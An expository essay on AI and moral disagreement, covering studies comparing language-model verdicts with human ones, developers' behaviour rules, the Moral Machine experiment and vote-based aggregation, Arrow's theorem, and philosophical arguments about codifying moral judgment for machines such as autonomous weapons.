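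One retelling describes a woman who struggles with housework after a car accident, and a husband who criticises the mess, withholds money and threatens to leave. The retelling refers to his "verbal abuse", so it already contains a judgment, as the mother's description of her daughter-in-law did. A model must also work out whom to judge, because the instructions identify that person only as "the main actor". If commenters approved of the woman and a model condemned the husband, the experiment would record a large gap between their verdicts even if they agreed about both people.

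Emotional wording can also change a model's verdict on the same act. Saim and Jiang added an emotion to each contested situation, so that someone bought the puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". In Qwen-3-8B, the most sensitive of the seven models they tested, positive emotions raised the acceptability rating by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative emotions lowered it by 1.15. Remorse was an exception and made acts more acceptable. The study's human annotators showed no such systematic shift. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were much less sensitive than the smaller models, so a newer model might also be less affected by GPT-4o-mini's choice of words.

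Commenters on Reddit can read one another's replies before they write, so their verdicts may not be independent. Some may join the majority or stay silent when they disagree, which would make a thread look more united than 32 people judging alone would be. The forum also attracts English speakers who like to discuss other people's quarrels. Even a perfect match would therefore show only that a model had reproduced the spread of verdicts in these threads.

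A smaller problem is that the paper's two versions give different balances of human verdicts. In the published version, 63% of comments condemned the writer and 27% did not. The preprint by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) reverses these figures. Both pairs add up to 90%, although the researchers kept only those two verdicts. The main results are the same in both versions. But the preprint adds that the models usually chose "acceptable" on divided dilemmas, and without a reliable balance of human verdicts it is hard to tell whether the models were too lenient overall.

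### What newer models can list

The ten models in the Reddit experiment include GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all of which are now old. Zhu and Lazar (2026) assess later models more favourably in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They use MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should consider. When a model is asked to discuss a dilemma, its answer covers about 70% of the checklist. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair because the model, unlike the philosophers, was not asked to write a checklist.

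When given the philosophers' task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced checklists that captured 88.0% and 89.0% of the human considerations on 100 dilemmas. Their ordinary answers scored 68.2% and 70.9%. So a model can list many considerations that it leaves out of a normal reply. The narrow range of values in the Reddit experiment may likewise partly reflect the researchers' request for a verdict with a concise explanation.

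But the test may be too easy to show much about moral ability. The checklists from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the human considerations, although its ordinary answers scored 54.4%. A long list of general points, such as who might be harmed and whether anyone made a promise, could match much of what a philosopher wrote about almost any dilemma. Another language model also classified which points matched.

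The considerations on both sides help a model present the range of reasonable answers, but they do not indicate how many people find each side convincing. A model could list every reason for and against paying the brother's tuition and still output "acceptable" in 27 of 32 runs. Zhu and Lazar's results therefore do not show whether the gap on divided dilemmas has closed.

### The same verdict on different grounds

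A model and a person may give the same verdict but different reasons for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* tests this on 500 short items from an ethics benchmark. Three people judged each item and, for many items, chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did the same. Each model matched the human majority's verdict on 88–89% of the items.

Their grounds overlapped much less. The paper measures overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping, and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlaps were:

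| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

People's grounds overlapped with a model's only slightly less than with each other's, so the low figures are not by themselves evidence that models judge on principles foreign to people. (The figures for a person and a model also include several smaller open models.) The three leading models were much closer to one another than people were, so a court or forum that consulted all three would get a less varied set of reasons than it would from three people.

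The models' choices also leaned in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often chose irrelevance as the ground, in 38% of cases, while the leading models most often chose moral wrongness, in 57%. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

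The difference could matter when the case changes. Suppose the driver says instead that the car is borrowed. Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, since borrowing a car has nothing to do with tolls, but someone who rejected the first because theft is wrong would need a different reason to reject this one. Similarly, Marta and Paul made the same choices except when a patient's age was between 30 and 70.

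The chosen grounds are only what people and models reported, and the paper does not claim that these grounds produced the verdicts. The human comparison is also narrow, because all five annotators had a broadly Central European background and the researchers selected the 500 items because they seemed to depend on moral considerations. People elsewhere might have called the stolen car morally wrong as well.

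*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares the motives that people and language models attribute to a doctor in a scenario about fraudulent billing. The doctor knows about the fraud and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Five models rated the same cases while playing respondents of different ages and genders.

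The models broadly agreed with people that the doctor who reported the fraud had a better character than the one who stayed silent. The motives they assigned were different. The figures below show how the ratings changed when the doctor spoke up:

| | People in the smaller group | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
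| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought the whistleblowing doctor was doing a duty, but they did not think the doctor was any kinder, and they suspected more hostility. Every model attributed a greater wish to help to the doctor. In Stevenson's terms, people and models largely agreed in attitude towards the doctor but differed in belief about the doctor's motives. Researchers who compared only the character ratings would have missed this difference.

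The spread was too narrow here as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 200 people of varied ages and genders in each of the four versions, and in two versions all 200 gave the doctor's sense of duty exactly the same average rating. Like the Reddit experiment, the study used models that are no longer new, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its human ratings cover one story about one profession, so they are not evidence that models idealise people in general.

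### What developers tell their models to do

Companies that run chatbots publish rules on how their models should behave, and these rules favour some of Sorensen and colleagues' aims over others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under an earlier version, whose headings are reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should "assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version forbids models to steer users by emphasising some views and leaving out others. A model asked about taxes, for instance, should give arguments on both sides.

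The rule against selective emphasis serves the aim of presenting the range of reasonable answers. The rule about the opinion spectrum also lets a user ask for one side, which serves the aim of adopting a stated viewpoint. A nurse could ask for an even-handed account of the two patients' claims, or for the strongest argument for the man.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's own judgment. *Claude's new constitution* says that the company wants Claude to be good, wise and virtuous, and to show skill and sensitivity in real decisions. A repost of the announcement includes the rest of the sentence, which extends this to cases of "moral uncertainty and disagreement". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) quotes a passage saying that Claude should act in ways that people from many different ethical traditions would regard as sensible, open to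 other views and culturally sensitive, and that Claude, like a person, does not need to settle the hard questions of moral philosophy first.

This standard is closest to the aim of presenting the range of reasonable answers, because both require someone to judge what people with different views could accept. It does not exactly match any of the three aims, though, since Claude could meet it by explaining both patients' claims or by recommending one patient in a way that supporters of the other would find reasonable. Robinson's objection to compromise solutions applies here too, because Ben may find the recommendation thoughtful and still reject it.

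None of these rules requires a model to match the spread of human verdicts, which makes sense for advice. A chatbot that matched the nurses' 55–45 split would randomly recommend the man to some nurses and the woman to others, even if they all had the same file, and none of them would learn that there were good reasons for the other choice. Matching the spread is more useful to a researcher who wants to predict a survey, or to a moderator who wants to know how many members a comment would offend.

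Most people who ask a chatbot for advice see one reply, so Russo and colleagues also tried combining several value profiles into a single answer that covers different perspectives. One hundred people each compared such answers with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the combined answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and as about equally clear and useful. But they preferred the combined answer in only 258 of the 500 comparisons, or 51.6%. Russo and colleagues report this difference as significant, although a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people wanted the wider range of views.

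## From many verdicts to one decision in the Moral Machine

A chatbot can explain both sides of a dilemma and leave the decision to its user, but a driverless car whose brakes have failed has to go one way or the other. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built a website, the Moral Machine, to ask people what such a car should do. Some of them then built a program that turns the answers into a single choice.

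In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one accident, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The dilemmas tested nine preferences: for people or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, the fit or the less fit, high or low social status, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving.

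The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues measure a preference as the probability that characters with an attribute are saved minus the probability for characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age the difference is 0.49, so if one side is young and the other old, visitors save the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

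Nearly 493,000 visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences, and Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is not essential information for policymakers. But this finding concerns group averages. When choices split 75–25, a quarter of them still go against the majority, even if age and income do not predict who makes them.

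Countries differed more. The researchers compared 130 countries on all nine preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they were used to seeing people break such rules. Respondents from different countries may therefore have pictured different streets when they judged the same case, as with the poisoned well.

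Differences in people's reluctance to act may also explain some of the cultural difference. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* used American students' ratings of how much they valued various people and things to predict how British and Chinese students would choose in similar dilemmas. With the ratings alone, the model explained 32% of the variation in the Chinese students' average choices and response times. Adding a bias towards doing nothing raised this to 93%. This shows that two groups can choose differently without valuing the victims differently. But the samples were small and the model predicts averages, not individuals, so it does not show that everyone shares the same values.

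The Moral Machine's sample is very large but self-selected. Awad and colleagues defend it on the grounds that culturally similar countries gave similar answers, which would be unlikely if people had clicked at random. However, the same pattern could appear if visitors from every country were unusually young or unusually interested in cars. The countries compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so an average over all visitors mostly reflects the places where the website was popular.

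### One model per visitor, then an average

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million of the website's comparisons, made by 1.3 million people, to build a system that can decide new dilemmas. It works in four steps:

1. Describe each outcome with 23 numbers. They record whether the people concerned are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as "girl" or "male executive"), and how many there are in total.
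2. Fit 23 weights to each visitor's choices. An outcome's score for that visitor is the weighted sum of its 23 numbers.
3. Average each weight over all the visitors.
4. In a new dilemma, score every outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The individual models resemble those for kidney patients. If outcome A scores s_A for a visitor and outcome B scores s_B, then

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(s_A − s_B)

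where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The averaging happens in advance because a car with a split second to act cannot consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

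The individual models are fitted to very little data. Visitors made about 14 comparisons each on average, fewer than the number of weights in each model. In a simulation with only ten features, decisions based on the fitted weights of 20 voters matched those based on their true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Many visitors did not finish a session. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used only people who had judged all 13 dilemmas and had not answered more than once, which left 51,122 of 1.3 million. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error in the individual models to cancel out when they are averaged. They also describe a project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered up to 100 questions each. The models fitted to those answers predicted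 people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

None of the 23 features records whether the car has to swerve, so the model cannot represent the simple principle that the car should stay on course, whoever is in front of it. More data would not correct this omission. If much of the difference between Chinese and British respondents lies in their reluctance to act, the average leaves out much of their disagreement.

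### When the majority and the average disagree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once they have averaged the voters' weights. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support, will accept the option with the highest average score. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. But averaging has already merged the voters into one model, and a different way of merging them could have produced a different winner.

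Suppose a car can save either two elderly people or one child, and three respondents have these preferences:

| | Score for the elderly minus score for the child | Probability of choosing the elderly |
|---|---|---|
| First respondent | +0.2 | 58% |
| Second respondent | +0.2 | 58% |
| Third respondent | −1.0 | 16% |
| Average | −0.2 | 44% |

If each respondent casts one vote for the outcome they prefer, the elderly people survive by two votes to one. The average score is −0.2, so the averaged model saves the child. The two procedures give opposite decisions, even though all three respondents' preferences are known exactly and both procedures are simple arithmetic.

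Noothigattu and colleagues tested their averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas with two outcomes, and it chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. The test would miss the conflict in the table, however, so this figure doesn't show that such conflicts are rare. To run the vote, the researchers repeatedly picked a visitor's model at random and drew a choice according to that model's probabilities. For the three respondents, the elderly would win only 44% of these draws, so the test would record agreement on saving the child. The two methods disagree only when someone's preference is more extreme. With differences of +1, +1 and −2.5, the elderly win 56% of the draws although the average score still favours the child. The test also compares two uses of the same fitted models, and nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors themselves would have voted on the test dilemmas.

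### A voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting has its own difficulty when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the car can save a child, a pregnant woman or two elderly people, and three voters rank them:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Child | Elderly | Woman |
| Voter 2 | Elderly | Woman | Child |
| Voter 3 | Woman | Child | Elderly |

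Voters 1 and 3 prefer the child to the elderly people. Voters 1 and 2 prefer the elderly people to the woman, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the woman to the child. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever outcome the car chooses, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, first published in the early 1950s, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. There must be at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks all the options, with ties allowed. The collective ranking must also cover all the options and be transitive, so that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. No rule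 of this kind can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y, and not on where they place other options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows for every pair of options, whatever the others think.

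Majority voting meets the four conditions but can fail to produce a transitive ranking. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter places it, always produces one but breaks the third condition. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options, where half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points from one voter of each kind and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. If u and v drop out, the rankings become x, y, w and y, w, x, and y wins by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. In a self-driving car, detecting two extra escape routes could therefore change who dies, even if the car takes neither.

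The theorem shows that any rule based on rankings must lack some property that most people would want. Collective decisions can still be computed, since a program can easily calculate a Borda count. The theorem also does not apply to a single choice between two outcomes, the only kind of choice that the Moral Machine's visitors faced.

Arrow's theorem also does not directly cover the averaged model, because the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, while the model uses scores, which show how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another. With this extra information, averaging always gives a transitive result, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares x with y without looking at other options.

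The averages are then meaningful only if we can compare one person's unit of preference with another's. Suppose we measured the third respondent's preferences in a larger unit, so that −1.0 became −0.3. This person's rankings would stay the same, but the average would rise from −0.2 to about +0.03 and the car would save the elderly people. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers each option but cannot compare those strengths between people.

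Noothigattu and colleagues' models share a unit, but it measures consistency. A difference of 1 means that a person makes the same choice 84% of the time, so the third respondent outweighs the other two because they waver more. They may waver because both deaths horrify them, as the kidney studies suggested some people do, while the third respondent may click on the child every time without much thought. With so few answers, the size of a visitor's weights is also hard to estimate. If some set of weights reproduces all of the visitor's choices, doubling the weights always fits better, so their size depends on whatever limit the fitting procedure imposes. Giving everyone weights of the same total size would prevent a few people from dominating, but then someone who hardly cares would count as much as someone who cares a great deal.

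### What a minority gets from an average

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse what happens when everyone's weights have the same total size. They imagine a majority and a minority, each with a single set of weights. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees they disagree on all of them.

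One might expect a minority of 25% to win a quarter of the disputes. By Feffer and colleagues' formula, it wins fewer:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 23% |
| 90° | 50% | 20% |
| 150° | 17% | 9% |

The minority loses most where the groups disagree most. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows but closer to the majority's, and proportionally closer as the angle between them widens. Members of a real group differ from one another, and Feffer and colleagues assume otherwise only to isolate the effect of averaging.

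People might also misreport their preferences if their answers controlled real cars, though visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority acting together can always exaggerate just enough to move the average exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports. Sometimes the two groups would keep changing their reports in response to each other, but whenever they settle, the majority wins every dispute.

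Using the median instead of the average reduces the reward for exaggerating. The median of +0.2, +0.2 and −1.0 is +0.2, and it stays there if the third respondent claims −10. But the median also ignores how strong that respondent's preference is, as a majority vote does. Random dictatorship instead picks one person at random for each decision and follows that person's preferences. A minority of 25% then wins a quarter of the disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on a draw, as in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Feffer and colleagues recommend that people also deliberate rather than rely on an aggregation rule alone.

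### Whether a popular choice is a right one

All of these rules take people's preferences as given, and some of those preferences are hard to defend. If visitors would rather save an executive than a homeless person, an accurate average of their preferences gives the executive some priority. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that the experiment was, according to Awad, meant to be purely descriptive, but that several of the same researchers later proposed using the data to automate decisions. It asks how anyone would know that the system's choices are moral. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one.

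The same paper points out that the Moral Machine leaves out race and ethnicity. Most people will be glad of this, but the omission is an ethical choice that did not come from the visitors' votes. Once designers remove race because it should not matter, they need a reason to keep gender, fitness and status. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their features are contentious. They also note that the data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, though a real car would rarely be certain that swerving would kill three people.

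One reply is that surveys of this kind can inform debate and show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, but are not meant as a blueprint for cars. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a study of traffic dilemmas in virtual reality, takes this view. Age is one source of such conflict. In 2017 a German government commission proposed ethical rules for driverless cars that prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that the commission will have to explain its rule and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that it should give way to the public. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some researchers favour a hybrid method that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment.

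This is a good defence of the survey, but not of a system that acts on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues reply instead that centuries of moral philosophy have not produced agreed principles and the car still has to do something. They suggest adding ethical and legal principles as they become available and using the vote where those principles give no answer. Applying the German rule would then mean deleting age from the list of features. Their proposal makes the vote less dangerous, but it requires something other than the vote to determine when to overrule it.

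### Choosing how to handle the disagreement

In Robinson's terms, the German rule is a moral solution, because it applies a principle whatever the public thinks, and the averaged model is a compromise solution. The same average could also serve as an epistemic solution if it is treated as evidence of the moral truth. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggest that combining many people's views may cancel out their individual moral mistakes.

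How to treat the third respondent depends on whether the average is meant as a compromise or as evidence of the right answer. In a compromise, this person's strong preference deserves extra weight because they lose more if the child dies. If the answers are evidence, one extreme answer among three may be a mistake, and a careful estimate might discount it. Robinson also doubts that crowds are wise about morality. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote would produce "folk morality", just as a vote on physics would produce folk physics.

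She considers moral solutions the weakest of the three. Picking one theory is hard to justify when people disagree about which is true, and principles that everyone accepts don't settle the remaining disagreements. She considers neither compromise nor epistemic solutions better in general. Both can give everyone an equal say and tend to avoid extremely unpopular decisions.

People can also disagree about which kind of solution to use. Robinson's example is a rule requiring seat belts, which some people support because it saves lives and others reject because it restricts freedom. A program could treat it as uncertain whether the rule is right, but as certain that the dispute should be settled by a compromise, perhaps a small fine for not wearing a seat belt. If people also disagree about compromising, the program needs a method for handling that disagreement, and so on. Eventually it has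 to rely on a method that it does not test.

A further vote to choose the rule may help little, as the three respondents show. Suppose they care about the choice of rule exactly as much as they care about its result. The first two then favour majority voting with a strength of 0.2 each, and the third favours averaging with a strength of 1.0. Majority voting wins by two to one if they choose the rule by majority vote, but averaging wins if they choose it by averaging.

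Robinson proposes choosing the option with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong together with what would be lost by doing so. Designers cannot avoid contentious choices, but they can compare the risks. She thinks, for example, that guessing people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases may be much riskier than consulting moral philosophers about the right to healthcare, whether or not the first method is a compromise and the second epistemic.

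Her proposal does not end the regress, because people who disagree about whether age matters are also likely to disagree about how bad it would be to ignore it. Robinson accepts that identifying and weighing moral risks raises unanswered questions, and she assumes throughout that there are moral facts to get wrong. She allows that if there are none, compromise may be the only kind of solution that makes sense. But some comparisons are easy on almost any view. For example, a model fitted to 100 considered answers from each person affected is less risky than one fitted to 14 clicks from each person who happened to visit the website.

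### Asking language models instead

A developer could skip the survey and let a language model decide. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The proprietary models and the larger open ones came relatively close to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models overemphasized particular principles. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on similar dilemmas in more than 100 languages. The models' agreement with people varied considerably with the language.

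We would expect models that give one answer too often, as others did on the divided Reddit dilemmas, to overemphasize preferences. People's preference for saving the young is 0.49, for example, but a model that saved the young in every dilemma would have a preference of 1. Models that match the Moral Machine's averages also match whatever was unusual about its visitors.

### Drafting a statement that opponents can endorse

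Visitors to the Moral Machine never had to respond to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives people a way to do so, called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts a text that people who disagree might all accept, rather than choosing between fixed options.

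Each member of a small group writes their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The members read it and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one comparison, a group member acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement, and participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within the groups moved closer together after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to the critics' views as well as the majority's. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

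A lead of 56 to 44 over untrained mediators is modest, and professional mediators might do better. Arrow's theorem also still applies, because the system has to combine rankings of the drafts. But the theorem matters less here than in a crash, since members can reject a bad winner and ask for another, and new drafts can be better for everyone than any of the old ones. Errors in the individual models are also less dangerous than in Noothigattu and colleagues' system, because the people whose rankings the models predict are present to correct them.

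Agreement on a statement may not settle a case. The three respondents could all endorse the sentence "A car should save as many people as it can and take special care of children". This fairly summarizes what they have in common, but it does not determine whether the car should save the two elderly people or the child.

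## Arguments that no procedure could make moral decisions

Some philosophers think that every set of moral principles fails in some case, as the sentence about cars and children did, even when only one person is judging. If they are right, it seems nobody could write down everything a program would need to make moral decisions.

The philosopher John McDowell defended this view in his paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that however subtle a code of conduct is, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) quotes the passage.

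Anna could test McDowell's claim by trying to write down how she assigns intensive care beds. She starts with "The bed goes to whoever is most likely to die tonight without it." Then she meets a patient who will almost certainly die tonight even with the bed, so she adds that the bed must make a difference. The next patient has refused intensive care, so she adds that the patient must consent. Each time, she sees what to do before she sees how to amend the rule, and if McDowell is right, she will never finish amending it.

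Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment rests on general principles. One of his reasons is that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and not in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. A formula that gives each fact a fixed weight, like the simplest models of kidney choices, cannot represent this. Someone could add an exception for stolen books, but Dancy would expect that exception to have exceptions too.

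Many philosophers who believe in moral principles accept part of this argument, because applying a principle also takes judgment. A rule against cruelty does not settle whether a particular joke about a colleague was cruel.

### From uncodifiable judgment to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned the claim about codes into an objection to autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Most objections to such weapons concern faults that better engineering might remove, such as poor recognition of targets. Purves and colleagues wanted one that would apply to every future machine. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the argument in this form:

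1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Neither premise is about disagreement. Even if all soldiers agreed about every target, it might still be impossible to write down their judgment as a finite set of usable principles.

Purves and colleagues focus mostly on the second premise. For the limits of computers they rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce the intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. That is a reasonable worry about programs whose designers write every rule. But as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can also infer patterns from a large set of sample cases, or perhaps one day emulate a human brain. Programs have learned to recognise faces without explicit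 instructions, even though most of us can't write down how we recognise a friend's face.

Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained model is still a list of instructions, since it consists of many numbers and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. But then "codifiable" means something different in each premise. If any finite program counts as a code, the first premise is true, but McDowell and Dancy give little reason to accept the second. At most, they show that people cannot state principles that could replace judgment. If a code must consist of principles that people can state and use, the second premise is plausible but the first is false, because a program can run on numbers that nobody can read as principles, or look up verdicts in a finite table that contains no principles at all.

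A better objection to learned models is that, without principles, we can't show that they will judge new cases correctly. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 past attacks as justified or unjustified, and everyone in those files who carried a long tube on one shoulder was a fighter with a rocket launcher. A model could learn to treat carrying such a tube as enough to justify an attack. It would match the reviewers on every past case and then approve an attack on a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. If that rule were written down, anyone who read it could spot the mistake before the weapon was launched.

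Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 new cases drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 0.1%. But an enemy who learns how the weapon works will look for other kinds of cases. The testers also need to know what counts as a mistake. If reviewers split 60–40 over an attack, the testers have no single label to test the model against. Disagreement is therefore a problem for anyone trying to show that an uncodified model works, even though the argument about codes did not depend on it.

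People also learn much of their morality from examples, and nobody can prove that a soldier will judge the next case rightly. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* therefore sets the standard at the average soldier's performance rather than moral perfection. It discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who hopes to build a machine that behaves better than human troops. Arkin relies mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq War, in which soldiers admitted to or had witnessed a troubling number of war crimes, and many did not know what counted as one. The average soldier is a fair standard for deciding whether a weapon would do less harm. But a fault in a learned model will be present in every copy, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another.

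### Law that is good enough for a machine

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that critics overestimate what a moral machine would need. In MacIntosh (2016), *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, he points out that no person has to master all of morality either. Police officers decide whom to arrest, judges set penalties and legislators make the laws, so a machine would need to be competent only in its own role. He considers the body of law in North American countries a good first approximation to a written morality. A machine might pick up the rest by copying people's moral reflexes, even if nobody can describe them.

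MacIntosh even expects a mechanical general to be easier to build than a mechanical soldier. The general could ask a platoon leader about the importance of the target and the risk to civilians, then weigh the answers, while the soldier would have to recognise civilians itself. The comparison makes the general's task look easier than it is, because the platoon leader makes some of the moral judgements. For example, the platoon leader has to decide whether a boy who carries messages for the enemy is a civilian before the program can weigh the risk to him.

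MacIntosh's most provocative example is a mechanical judge. Each side in a case proposes an interpretation of the law. The program picks one at random, searches past decisions for statements that support the resulting verdict, and prints them as an argument. If it finds no support, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh thinks the law often has no uniquely right answer, and that "good enough is all that law ever is". He thinks people who did not know about the random choice might find the results perfectly plausible and the system fair enough to live under.

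If competent judges differ, MacIntosh's machine only has to give an answer within the range they could defend. The 1974 sentencing experiment suggests that this range can be very wide, since a loan shark's sentence ran from three years to 20. But a judge being able to defend 20 years does not make it fair to choose between three and 20 by lot. The prisoner can reasonably want someone to have thought about which sentence he deserved.

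MacIntosh also concedes to McDowell that people must sometimes break a law or a professional code, and doubts that another law always exists to specify when. He answers that machines could follow rules for finding rules, much as a constitution limits which laws a legislature may pass. They could test a proposed rule against a few basic principles, such as respecting rights and maximising happiness, which he thinks mostly agree. The principles may agree in most cases, but a program would still need a way to handle the rest.

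### The halting problem

Even if someone wrote down a complete moral code, a program might be unable to apply it to every case. This worry comes from the mathematics of computation. Some programs eventually finish, or halt, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

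The proof is short. Suppose that such a procedure exists, and call it H. We can then use H to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. It runs H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is "no", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that H is right about every program, so H cannot exist.

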